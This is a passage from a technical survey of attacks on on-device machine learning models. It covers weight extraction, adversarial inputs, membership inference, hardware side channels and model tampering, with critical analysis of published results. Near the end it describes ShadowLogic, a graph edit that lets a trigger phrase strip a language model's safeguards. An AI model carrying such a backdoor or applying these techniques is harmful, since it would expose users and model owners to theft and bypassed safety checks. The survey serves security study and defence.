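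Automated detection also flags some apps that contain no models. When Ren and colleagues checked ModelXRay's results by hand, they found that it had flagged 13.8% of the apps without models. One cause was that it searched for "rnn", an abbreviation for a type of neural network, and found those letters inside the ordinary programming name "PatternNode".

### Apple's built-in models

The Android surveys covered models that developers put in their apps. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined the models that Apple builds into its operating systems for tasks such as sorting text messages, predicting battery charging and suggesting apps. The researchers took files from six system images for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs, an older iPhone, and a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1 on a computer. They had jailbroken the virtual iPhone, which means removing Apple's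 restrictions on it.

The researchers counted 1,137 artifacts, including both complete models and separate files of weights. The total includes duplicates, so the number of distinct models is lower. All 22 iPad models in one format were identical to the iPhone versions, and most of the Apple TV models also had a match elsewhere. The virtual phone alone had 320 model files. The researchers also converted 155 compiled models into a form that Apple's public tools can load.

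Of the 1,137 artifacts, 368 (32%) had readable weights. For most file types, the researchers interpreted a sample of up to 64 kilobytes as ordinary decimal numbers and checked whether the numbers were plausible. This test can miss weights that Apple has stored in compressed form. It can also produce false positives, because it accepts samples in which every number is the same, such as a block of zeros. Of the 281 weight files that passed, 43 passed only on such samples. Excluding those files reduces the apparently readable weights from about 370 megabytes to 177. The test found no readable weights in the other 769 artifacts, but they are not necessarily encrypted.

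The researchers had working copies of the models, so they could test them as often as they liked, and they made more than 82,000 test runs. Most used standard alterations that require no knowledge of the weights. In one test, they inserted invisible characters between the letters of 20 text messages that the Indian-English message filter had classified correctly. The filter changed its answer on 13 of them. An outsider could send such messages without any access to the phone. However, the sample is tiny, and the researchers recorded the model's labels, not where the messages ended up in a real inbox.

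The researchers also edited weights on the virtual phone. In a model that helps decide whether to group events or show the most recent one, they overwrote four weights, which take up 16 of the weight file's 208 bytes (about 8%). This changed the prediction on seven of eight test inputs and produced an exact tie on the eighth. In a second model, which predicts whether the user will engage with a widget, reversing the signs of the weights in 64 bytes of the final layer changed every prediction from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged". The researchers saw these changes when they loaded the models themselves, and did not observe an Apple service acting on an altered prediction.

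Editing these models required far more access than reading them. Apple keeps its system files, including the models, in a read-only area of storage and checks a cryptographic seal on that area when the device starts. The researchers found no further check when the system loads an individual model. On their jailbroken device, they could make the area writable until the next restart, and restarting restored the original predictions. An attacker with administrator rights on a normal iPhone could read the models but could not make these edits. The researchers reason that someone who controlled the startup process could make lasting changes, but they did not demonstrate this.

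The researchers sent Apple three reports. One described a built-in hand-gesture model that crashes any program that loads it, and the other two described internal names and storage paths left in the files. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports, saying the findings do not cross a security boundary, and the researchers agree. They never reported the weight edits because that attack requires such deep access, so Apple's response does not cover those edits.

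### Language models and documented copying

Language models are much larger than the models in these surveys, and there seems to be no comparable count of how many apps or browsers leave their weights readable. *LM-Scout* (2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and found that 127 did not properly restrict access to the models. In many cases, it could automatically generate a script that gave an attacker unrestricted use of the model, potentially at the developer's expense. As with DeMistify, the attacker gets the model's answers but not its weights.

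The best evidence for browsers comes from a single product, the Gemini Nano file in Chrome. According to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Chrome downloads the file by default, and Google has begun to add a setting for deleting it. Google says in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* that the software it uses to run such models reaches hundreds of millions of devices.

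People have copied and republished Gemini Nano. *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers weights taken from a June 2024 version of Chrome Canary, an early test release of the browser. The uploader converted them to a common format in just over seven hours on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, and states that Google has not endorsed the conversion. A second uploader, wave-on-discord, posted another copy as *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, and the site lists two further models made from it.

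These are documented cases of someone copying a commercial on-device model and giving it away. Whether they are legally theft depends on Google's licence terms and the country, and the uploads do not show that Google lost money. Google also replaces the model regularly, and its *Model management in Chrome* explains that the browser checks for a new version each time it starts. A copy from 2024 will therefore be out of date but still usable.

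There are also signs of unpaid commercial use. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies contained the same model licence, including one licence that 12 companies used. The supplier Face++ charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline, so companies had an incentive to avoid paying. But some of these companies may have had permission to share, and the researchers did not establish that any had stolen a model. Their estimate that a thief could save about $772,000 in development costs is hypothetical, since $725,000 of it is a year's salary for an imagined team of five engineers.

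App surveys can detect a model file copied unchanged into another app, but not a stolen model that a competitor has retrained or runs on a private server.

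## What holding the weights adds to attacks on a model

Guyomard and colleagues had the SafetyCore model's weights when they made Google Messages blur three harmless pictures. The readable file they found had no description of the model's outputs, so they had to work out what those meant. The model takes in a colour image 224 pixels square and returns four numbers. The researchers tested it with explicit and innocent pictures, and only the explicit ones produced any numbers above 0.5. They used these results and the design of the last layer to infer that the model checks for several kinds of content at once, and to infer which loss function Google had probably used in training. They then used a program of fewer than 30 lines to alter the three harmless pictures until a converted copy of the model classed them as explicit.

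They also tried model inversion, without success. The search for a typical training image quickly collapsed, which they attribute to the variety of images within each class and to features that the classes probably share. Their employer, Skyld AI, sells protection for models, so they have a commercial interest in presenting the risk as serious. The blurred pictures are still good evidence, but readers have to trust their claim that explicit pictures would get through.

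The researchers did not try the same attack without the weights, so their case study shows that the attack is possible but not how much keeping the weights secret would have protected the model.

### Why gradients help

An image 224 pixels square, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Suppose a much simpler model than SafetyCore's calculates a single linear score from them:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅₀₅₂₈x₁₅₀₅₂₈

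Each input lies between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The gradient of this score with respect to the inputs is just the list of weights. An attacker who has the list can raise every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so together they add

150,528 × 0.0001 ≈ 15

A change of 0.01 is two or three of a screen's usual 256 brightness levels, which is hard to see. Raising a score from −7.5 to 7.5 raises the logistic probability from about 0.06% to 99.94%.

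An attacker who does not know the weights might choose the directions at random. About half the changes would then raise the score and half would lower it, so they would nearly cancel out. The net change typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score would move by about √150,528 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.04, almost 400 times less than if the attacker knew the weights.

Queries let the attacker do better than chance. If the model returns exact scores, the attacker can divide the inputs into 1,000 groups and use one query per group, changing the inputs in that group in random directions. The attacker keeps the changes that raised the score and reverses those that lowered it. Combined, these changes move the score by about 1. With 10,000 groups they move it by about 3, and with one query for every input they move it by the full 15. In this example, keeping the weights secret forces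 the attacker to use more queries but does not prevent the attack.

Neural networks are not linear, so the best direction changes as the image changes. Attackers therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Each recalculation takes about as much computation as running the model a few times if the attacker has the weights, and another round of queries if not.

Storing the weights in fewer bits (quantization) does not prevent the attack. Suppose the developer rounds the weights in the example to 8-bit integers that cover the range from −0.02 to 0.02. The 256 available values are about 0.00016 apart, so rounding changes each weight by less than 1%. With four bits, which allow 16 values, the error is at most about 13%. The attack uses only the signs of the weights, and rounding to eight or four bits does not change any of them.

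Rounding does create a practical obstacle, because it turns a smooth function into a staircase. The staircase is flat almost everywhere, and where it is flat the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. Phone inference engines also usually cannot calculate gradients. The attacker gets around both problems by converting the integers back into approximate decimal weights. Guyomard and colleagues noticed no significant difference between SafetyCore's quantized model and their decimal copy.

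### Tests on phone models

*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced REOM, the conversion tool that the SafetyCore researchers later used. The paper's 244 models came from Google Play apps and were all in the format of TensorFlow Lite, now called LiteRT. Existing tools could convert only 16 of them into a form that supports gradients, whereas REOM converted 226 (92.6%). The other 18 used custom or outdated operations for which REOM found no equivalent.

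The paper is best known for another result, in which the attack success rate rises from 10.23% to 89.03%. These percentages come from a single model, a classifier of everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection, although Tsiatsikas and colleagues list them next to "244 TFLite models". Zhou and colleagues attacked nine classifiers, including this one. For each, they prepared one set of altered images using the gradients of the converted copy and another using a surrogate, a similar public model that they had trained further for the same task. They then gave both sets to the original phone model and measured how often its answer became wrong, counting only images that it had classified correctly before they were altered.

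| Classifier | Small change, with weights | Small change, surrogate | Large change, with weights | Large change, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 89.0% | 4.6% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 2.6% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Cassava disease | 58.0% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 30.9% |
| Birds | 56.0% | 1.3% | 99.5% | 27.7% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 0.6% | 96.3% | 23.9% |
| Fruit | 2.9% | 0% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
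| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 0% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Plant disease | 0.8% | 0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

The well-known pair of percentages compares a small change made with the weights to a change 100 times the size made with the surrogate, so it mixes the advantage of having the weights with the advantage of making a larger change. When the changes were the same size, having the weights helped against all nine classifiers, but small changes almost never fooled four of them, even with the weights.

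Holding the weights mattered even more when the researchers wanted a particular wrong answer. With the weights and the large change, they got that answer for 72% to nearly 100% of images, depending on the classifier. Attacks using the surrogate never succeeded on more than 11%.

These percentages are more useful for comparing the two methods than for predicting attacks on real phones. The researchers measured the length of the change over the whole image, and their small change has a length of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread over thousands of pixels, saving the image with 256 brightness levels would erase most of the change.

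The surrogate also poorly represents an attacker who holds the device, because that attacker could query the original model and adjust the image after every output. *SoK* by Huang and colleagues describes a closer match, an attack in which researchers trained imitation models on outputs collected from apps. The original paper, *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (2021), reports an average success rate of 66.60% across ten apps. The apps and attack settings differ from those in the table, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the surrogate columns understate what a persistent attacker could do without the weights.

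Many developers adapt a public model for their own task, which gives attackers another starting point. Huang and colleagues report that an attack called Smart App Attack worked on 38 of 53 Android apps with such models. The attackers examined the model in the app, identified the public model it came from, and used the public model to build a close imitation. A developer who keeps only the adapted weights secret may therefore get less protection than expected if an attacker can guess the public model.

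### When a few queries are enough

Some black-box attacks need very few queries. In *GenDroid*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2023) attacked Drebin and MaMaDroid, two machine learning systems for detecting malicious Android apps, by changing parts of an app until the detector no longer flagged it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 99.12% of the time against Drebin with an average of 77 queries, whereas earlier methods needed over 1,000. Xu and colleagues also designed a defence that recognised up to 95.71% of the altered apps, so the high success rate applies to a detector without such a defence.

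There are other reasons to be cautious about the 99.12%. An altered malicious app is useful to an attacker only if it still does its harmful work. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) report in *DroidBreaker* that the GenDroid team checked only that the altered apps could be repackaged, and did not publish its code. The attack also changes only an app's calls to Android functions, so Scano and colleagues expect it to do poorly against detectors that examine other parts of the app.

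In their own study, the researchers ran attacks with and without the weights, each on 100 malicious apps per dataset. With the weights, they evaded Drebin and a hardened version, SecSVM, every time, changing an average of 8.6 components per app. Without the weights, they evaded Drebin in 94% of cases and SecSVM in 96%, within ten queries. In both settings, they ran 50 altered apps on a real phone, and 46 still behaved as before.

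The black-box attack changed far more components than the white-box attack, an average of 337. But this difference is not a fair measure of how much the weights help an attacker. The researchers let the black-box attack make up to 300 deliberate changes and the white-box attack no more than 50. They also limited the detectors in the white-box tests to 10,000 features, and the average of 337 includes attacks on two other detectors. The results do show that an attacker who doesn't mind making many changes can usually succeed without the weights.

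On a newer collection of apps, the black-box attack evaded APIGraph, a tougher detector, 66% of the time after 10 queries and 85% after 40.

Scano and colleagues also tested commercial products through VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through about 70 antivirus scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps, and 13% flagged them after an attack limited to ten queries. Signing the unchanged apps with a new certificate was enough to reduce the share to 22%, so part of the drop was unrelated to machine learning.

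### What secrecy is worth when queries are free

The difference between 77 queries and 1,000 matters to someone attacking an online service, which may charge for queries or block suspicious accounts, but hardly matters to someone running the model on their own phone. If the phone can process 50 images a second, one query for each of the 150,528 inputs in the linear example would take 50 minutes. Repeating this for each of 100 steps, as an attacker might with a neural network, would take about three and a half days. Better methods need far fewer queries than this crude one.

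Keeping the weights secret helps more when the app shows only a decision, such as whether it blurred a picture, because most queries then reveal little. That advantage disappears if the attacker can run the model through the app's own code and read the scores, as Ren and colleagues' tool allows for many apps. Secrecy also helps more when the attacker needs a very small change to the input or a specific wrong answer, since the surrogate attacks did worst in those tests.

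Hiding the weights of a filter or cheating detector mostly delays attackers, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's advice not to rely on keeping a design secret. The delay is useful if the owner can replace the model before attackers finish, and if images made to fool the old version fail against the new one.

Hiding the weights matters much more if the owner wants to prevent copying. A thief who has the file has an exact copy without querying the model. In tests of partial shielding, described in a later section, Zhang and colleagues found that access to the weights improved copying 4.24-fold over black-box access, but improved membership inference only 1.36-fold.

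### Finding out who was in the training data

For years, researchers had a theoretical reason to think that the weights would not help with membership inference at all. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, trace it to a 2019 proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues. The proof assumes that training is partly random and produces weights θ with a probability that depends only on the total loss over the training records:

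P(θ) ∝ exp(−(1/T) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ))

Here T describes how random the training is. Each record affects the probability only through its own loss. Anyone who knows a record's correct answer and sees the model's predicted probabilities can calculate that loss, so having the weights would not help an attacker.

Suri and colleagues show that the formula does not describe stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in steps using small random batches of records. With this method, the probability of ending up with particular weights also depends on gradients and on how sharply the loss curves around the final weights. The best possible membership test uses both, and calculating them requires the weights. The new proof also relies on assumptions, including that the loss is approximately bowl-shaped near the end of training. An attack the researchers built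 from it outperformed earlier ones, but only in simple settings.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) repeats the older view that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, on the grounds that the best strategy depends mainly on the loss.

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, compared the two kinds of attack on the same image classifiers. Their white-box attack relies on a theoretical result about certain neural networks, which is that training tends to produce weights that are roughly a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples:

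θ ≈ λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

Each g is a gradient that the attacker can calculate for one candidate image. The attacker looks for the multipliers λ that best reproduce the stolen weights. An image with a large multiplier probably helped shape the model, so the attacker guesses that it was in the training data.

In LiRA, the leading black-box attack, the attacker trains many reference models (256 in these tests), some with a given image and some without it, then checks which group the target model's loss on that image resembles. LiRA works best when the attacker knows the training recipe (such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data), the attacker knows what share of the candidate images were used in training, and the unused candidates come from the same source as the used ones. A thief who has only the model file cannot count on any of these conditions.

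By the usual overall measure, the two attacks were almost equal. This measure, called AUC, is the chance that an attack scores a random training image above a random outside image, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the image collection CIFAR-10, the white-box attack scored 0.81 and LiRA scored 0.80. A larger difference appeared when the researchers required near certainty, allowing only one false accusation per 10,000 outside images:

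| Images and conditions met | Members found by LiRA, without weights | Members found by ImpMIA, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 0.55% | 2.76% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 7.90% | 14.86% |
| CINIC-10, none | 2.27% | 5.32% |
| CINIC-10, all but the recipe | 5.81% | 3.67% |
| CINIC-10, all three | 7.59% | 3.67% |

In the CIFAR-10 test, the classifier was trained on 25,000 images, and the attacker had a pool of 80,000 candidates that included all of them. At these rates, the white-box attack would correctly identify about 690 training images and LiRA about 140, and each would wrongly identify five or six other images as training images. Either attack would miss more than 97% of the training images.

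On CINIC-10, LiRA found more members than the white-box attack when all three conditions held and when any one of them failed. The white-box attack found more only when all three failed. A thief with the weights could run either attack, so having them is never a disadvantage, but they may add little if the thief already knows a lot about the training and the data. The benefit also depends on how the attack uses the weights. An earlier white-box attack found only 0.05% of the members in the CIFAR-10 test, far fewer than LiRA.

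These tests favour the white-box attacker in one respect, because the pool contains the entire training set, which few thieves would have. Golbari and colleagues report that their method remains competitive when the pool contains only 10% of the training set. They tested standard research classifiers, not compressed models taken from phones.

The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the text a model produces. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a document and measures how closely its continuations match the wording of the rest. The attack performed about as well as white-box methods, and sometimes better. But researchers in this field often call an attack white-box if it uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which an attacker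 can obtain without the weights. The result may therefore be weak evidence about attacks that make full use of the weights.

### Reconstructing training data

It is uncertain how much the weights help an attacker reconstruct training data. No controlled study seems to have compared white-box and black-box inversion against the same on-phone model, and the failed attempt on SafetyCore is a single case.

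According to Golbari and colleagues, researchers used a white-box attack in 2022 to recover dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images from a network's weights. The researchers used the same theory as the membership attack, but had to search for the images as well as the multipliers. Golbari and colleagues say that all such reconstructions have needed simple networks and training sets of at most a few thousand examples. A small medical model trained on a few hundred patients might fit that description, but a filter trained on a large and varied collection of photographs would not.

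An attacker who can read a model's intermediate results may be able to recover the user's own data more easily than the training data. Some systems run the first layers of a network on the phone and send the results to a server, which runs the rest, partly to avoid sending the original photograph. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2021 attack that reconstructed recognisable images from such results after as many as 42 layers, without any real training data.

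## Laboratory experiments that read a model through hardware leaks

Someone who has the device but cannot read the model's file or memory can still take measurements of the hardware while the model runs. A large layer takes longer to run than a small one, and a chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it multiplies. Depending on the measurement, side channels like these can reveal the model's architecture, its weights or the user's inputs.

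Some of these attacks need only a program running on the same machine, while others need a probe on or near the chip (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*). An attacker with administrator rights usually has easier options, such as copying the decrypted model from memory. Side channels matter more when the attacker lacks those rights or the hardware prevents the attacker from reading the weights. Huang and colleagues consider it practical for attackers to observe a model on their own phone, but harder on somebody else's. Enclaves also leak information, and a later section covers HyperTheft, an attack that exploits one of these leaks.

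### Timing a shared cache

A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that it can read much faster than main memory. In an attack called Flush+Reload, a spy program removes a piece of shared data from the cache, waits, and then times how long it takes to read that data again. A fast read means another program used the data in the meantime. The spy needs no administrator rights, but it must run on the same machine as the program it spies on and share some memory with it, such as the code of a common software library.

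Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and the libraries that do this split large matrices into blocks. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) counted these blocks by monitoring the processor's cache and used the counts to work out the sizes of the matrices. This greatly narrowed the list of architectures the victim could be running but did not reveal the weights.

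*Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2024; accepted by a conference in 2022) adapted this method and measured how much it helped an attacker copy a model through queries. The researchers ran an image classifier on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-9700 processor. The spy watched three functions in OpenBLAS, an open-source mathematics library.

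In one test, the attack estimated that a classifier's square input images were 129 pixels wide, when they were actually 128. The spy counted 13 rounds of a loop in which the library handles 320 rows per round, except in the last two, which are shorter. The first 11 rounds accounted for 3,520 rows, and the duration of the last two suggested about 598 more, for a total of roughly 4,118. The true number was 4,096, or 64 × 64, because the first layer applied its filter at 64 positions across the image and 64 down. The filter moved two pixels at a time, which the researchers assumed the attacker already knew, so the image had to be about twice 64 pixels wide. Correcting for the filter's size gave the estimate of 129.

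They then queried the classifier with unrelated photographs and trained copies on its answers, using a different image size for each copy. The table gives each copy's accuracy as a percentage of the original's.

| What the model classifies | Copy at 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels (correct) | 129 pixels (leaked estimate) | 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 22% | 78% | 97% | 99% | 94% |
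| Everyday objects | 43% | 75% | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| Birds | 15% | 59% | 91% | 87% | 87% |

The paper is known for improving extraction by up to 5.8 times, the ratio of 87% to 15% in the bird test. It describes this as the advantage over an attacker who knows nothing about the model, but the figure holds only if that attacker guesses 32 pixels, the worst of the sizes tested. An attacker who guessed 224 pixels, a very common size, would have matched the 87% on birds without any side channel.

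Learning the input size from the leak helped an attacker more when the victim used an unusual size. Against classifiers that took 32-pixel images, copies with the same input size reached 86% to 96% of the original's accuracy, while 224-pixel copies reached only 15% to 28%. A copy of the right size trained on 30,000 queries sometimes beat one of the wrong size trained on 90,000. However, someone who holds the device may not need the cache to find the size, because the app's own code often resizes photographs to fit the model. An attacker with unlimited queries could also try each of the common sizes.

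Knowing the architecture helped much less. When Lee and colleagues copied a VGG16 network and kept the image size the same, copies built on three other large networks came within two percentage points of a copy built on VGG16. A leaked architecture is more useful for other attacks, such as solving equations for the weights or reading them with a probe, which require knowing how the layers fit together.

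### Reading conversations with a local language model

A language model looks up each token in a table, which loads that token's row into the cache. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, wrote a spy program that opens the same model file and times reads of the rows to find out which tokens the model has just processed. The model also looks up each token it generates, so the answers leak along with the prompts.

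Generated tokens appear one at a time at regular intervals, which reveals their order. The model processes prompt tokens together, so the spy sees them out of order. The researchers trained other language models to remove errors from the recovered answers and put the prompts back in order.

The researchers tested the attack on five models with roughly 3 to 10 billion weights, running in the inference engine llama.cpp on a PC with an Intel i9-13900K processor and a consumer Nvidia GPU. The reconstructed answers differed from the originals by an average of 5.2% and the reconstructed prompts by 17.3%, measured by the number of characters that would need changing. Using a GPU did not prevent the attack, because common inference engines run the table lookup on the main processor by default.

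The average for prompts mostly reflects short ones, with a mean length of 24 tokens. For prompts of about 180 to 210 tokens, around two thirds of the reconstructed text was wrong, although it usually kept the general meaning.

The victim of this attack is the user, who may have chosen a local model to keep conversations private. The attack does not help anyone steal the model, since in its basic form the spying program must already be able to read the model file. Storing the file where other programs cannot read it would block the basic form, but Gao and colleagues say that an attacker could instead exploit an operating system feature that merges identical blocks of memory.

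### Profiling a GPU

Each type of layer makes a GPU run particular functions for particular lengths of time. In *EZClone*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2023) recorded profiles of this activity for 36 public image architectures. A classifier trained on the profiles identified the architecture with 100% accuracy from just three features.

*InferNet* (2023), a later version of the study, reports that three quarters of the profiles were used for training and the rest for testing, with every architecture in both groups. The test therefore shows that the attack could recognise an architecture it had been trained on, but not that it could work out a new one. Recognition may be enough when a developer has adapted a public model, as in the Smart App Attack.

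A program sharing the GPU with the model can also collect timing information. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack called Leaky DNN, in which delays as the GPU switches between programs reveal the victim model's layers and their sizes. This could matter on rented machines where customers share a GPU. Timing can also reveal something about the input, because some networks save time by skipping multiplications by zero, and the number skipped depends on the image.

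Some laboratory attacks rely on better measurements than a thief could easily obtain. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) reconstructed architectures from memory traffic on an Nvidia K40 GPU, but the researchers recorded the traffic with Nvidia's own profiling software in place of a physical probe on the memory connection. Their experiment shows what an attacker could learn from the traffic, but not how well an attacker could measure it.

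### Recovering an architecture with a probe

A chip emits radio waves that vary with the work it is doing. An attacker can hold a small probe over the chip and record the signal each time the model runs. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recorded these signals from Google's Edge TPU, a chip designed to run neural networks on small devices. They removed the cooling fan and heat sink from a development board and scanned the chip for the spot with the strongest signal.

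Earlier attacks of this kind mostly matched a recording to a list of known models. The new method identified one layer at a time by running up to 5,530 possible versions of it on the same board and choosing the one whose signal best matched the victim's. Across 18 image models, it recovered an average of 99.91% of the layer settings, such as the type of layer and the size of its filters, but it did not recover any weights.

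Each layer took about three hours, so a 28-layer model would take three and a half days, and the largest model in the study, with 242 layers, would take about a month. The attacker must also be able to load test models onto the board.

The 99.91% does not cover how the layers are connected. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of several earlier ones, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess which ones. Their method for finding some of these connections requires setting chosen weights in the victim's model to zero, and they did not demonstrate how an attacker would do that.

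### Recovering weights with a probe

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers with built-in GPUs. Earlier attacks had read weights from microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips, but a GPU is harder to attack because it runs many calculations at once.

The method works because a chip's signal tends to get stronger or weaker with the number of ones in the binary number it is handling. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a weight is 3 or 5, and records the signal while the chip multiplies the weight by each of four known inputs.

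| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | Ones in binary | Product if the weight is 5 | Ones in binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 |
| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 |

The attacker can infer a weight from the input that produces the strongest signal. For example, if the signal is strongest when the input is 5, the weight is probably 3. Noise hides the differences in signal strength in any single recording, so the attacker needs a great many. Because the GPU adds up the products in steps, the attacker can find one weight, calculate the running total, and use that to find the next.

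On the older board, which stored weights as 16-bit numbers, the researchers tested about 35,000 possible values for each weight. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, using up to 20 million recordings. Making the recordings took ten days, and aligning them took a day or two. After that, recovering each weight took about six minutes.

At that rate, extracting a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, or about four days if the attacker divided the work among 1,000 machines. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the resources to extract all of EfficientNet-B0's several million parameters, but that a well-funded company or government would have enough. They expect the same recordings to work for deeper layers, so the work would grow mainly with the number of weights. At the same rate, a language model with seven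 billion weights would take about 80,000 machine-years.

On the newer board, where the weights were 8-bit numbers, the team recovered 316 weights from the first layer of EfficientNet-B0. Each weight has only 256 possible values, but in deeper layers the GPU combines four weights in a single step, which leaves more than four billion combinations to test. An attacker could isolate one weight by setting the inputs to the other three to zero. The researchers showed that this works on a separate single-layer network, but not deep inside a larger model.

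The attacker must also know the architecture and have an identical board to practise on. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which a model owner cannot do if the attacker owns the board.

Recovering a user's input can be more realistic than recovering millions of weights. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues present an electromagnetic attack that recovers inputs from the Edge TPU, and point out that such devices may process fingerprints, faces or medical images. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a remote attack that recovered inputs through the power use of reprogrammable chips in the cloud, so attacks that measure power do not always require physical access to the device.

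### Countermeasures and their costs

Constant timing makes a calculation take the same time whatever the data. A network that normally skips multiplications by zero would have to perform them, losing the time that skipping saves. Lee and colleagues suggest adding dummy rows and columns to the first layer so that the cache doesn't reveal the size of the input image. TPUXtract suggests inserting dummy operations between layers or running other work at the same time. Neither team measured the overhead of its suggestions.

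Masking splits each secret number into random shares, as multi-party computation does, but within a single chip. It gives stronger guarantees than adding noise, but slows the model down and often needs specially designed hardware. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that masking, like some other countermeasures, is too demanding for microcontrollers. Horvath and colleagues also suggest shuffling the order of the multiplications. However, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) argue in *No TPU Left Behind* that existing shuffling methods do not suit GPUs and TPUs, because they are designed for chips that do the multiplications one after another.

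The researchers tested an alternative that works on an unmodified Edge TPU. The developer trains several versions of a layer's weights, all about equally accurate, and the device chooses one at random each time the model runs. The attacker's recordings then mix signals from different weights. For a version of EfficientNet, they protected the first two layers with three sets of weights each. The model file grew by 4% and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.1%. The time per image rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds because the chip cannot skip unused versions, so it calculates all three and multiplies the unwanted results by zero.

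To measure the remaining leak, the researchers compared recordings made with one fixed input to recordings made with random inputs:

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

Here μ is the average signal in each group, σ² is its variance and N is the number of recordings. By convention, a score above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a detectable leak. The defence reduced the highest score by 71% in the first layer of EfficientNet and 49% in the second. Because the score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, an attacker could restore the original scores with roughly 12 times as many recordings for the first layer and 4 times as many for the second.

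In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, using eight very different sets of weights brought most of the second layer's scores below 4.5. That test used 20,000 recordings, whereas Horvath and colleagues used up to 20 million. With a thousand times as many recordings, the same leak would produce a score about 32 times higher. The test also measured only the scores and did not include an attempt to steal the weights, so it remains unclear how much longer an actual theft would take.

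## Experiments that alter a model or the software that runs it

Side channels let an attacker read a model without disturbing it, but some attackers want to change what the model does, for instance to get a banned image past a filter or to make a service fail. The simplest way is to edit the model file or the code around it, which requires permission to write to the device. Someone who can only run an ordinary program on the same machine may still be able to flip bits of the model in memory. A malicious supplier needs no access to the device if its holder downloads the supplier's model and runs it.

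### Edited models and input code

In *DeepPayload* (2021), researchers added a small branch to finished phone models. The branch examines the input and produces a number c, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The altered model then returns

output = (1 − c) × f(x) + c × t

where f(x) is the original answer and t is the answer the attacker wants. Without the trigger, users get the original answer. The method worked on models from 54 of the 116 Android apps the researchers examined.

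*Beyond the Model* (2023) altered the code that prepares a model's input and left the model itself unchanged. Even an intact model gives poor results if this code resizes a photograph wrongly, turns it on its side or mixes up its colours. The attack succeeded on 261 (81.56%) of 320 apps that used ML Kit, Google's toolkit for developers.

Both studies measured how many apps were open to tampering, and neither found anyone tampering with them. The access needed also varies by platform. For example, changing a few bytes of Apple's built-in models required a jailbroken phone. A signature check on the model file would detect the added branch but not changes to the input code.

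*ShadowLogic* (2025) applies the idea of an added branch to language models by editing the computational graph, the part of some model files that lists the operations to perform. When a prompt begins with a trigger phrase, the edited graph adds a set of numbers to the model's internal values, which removes the model's safeguards against harmful content.

### How a program flips bits it cannot write to

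Computer memory stores each bit as electrical charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same row thousands of times between refreshes, until a nearby bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The program reads only its own memory, so it doesn't need administrator rights or permission to access the data it damages.

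Like side channels, Rowhammer is mainly useful to attackers without administrator rights, such as malware or a stranger sharing a rented GPU.

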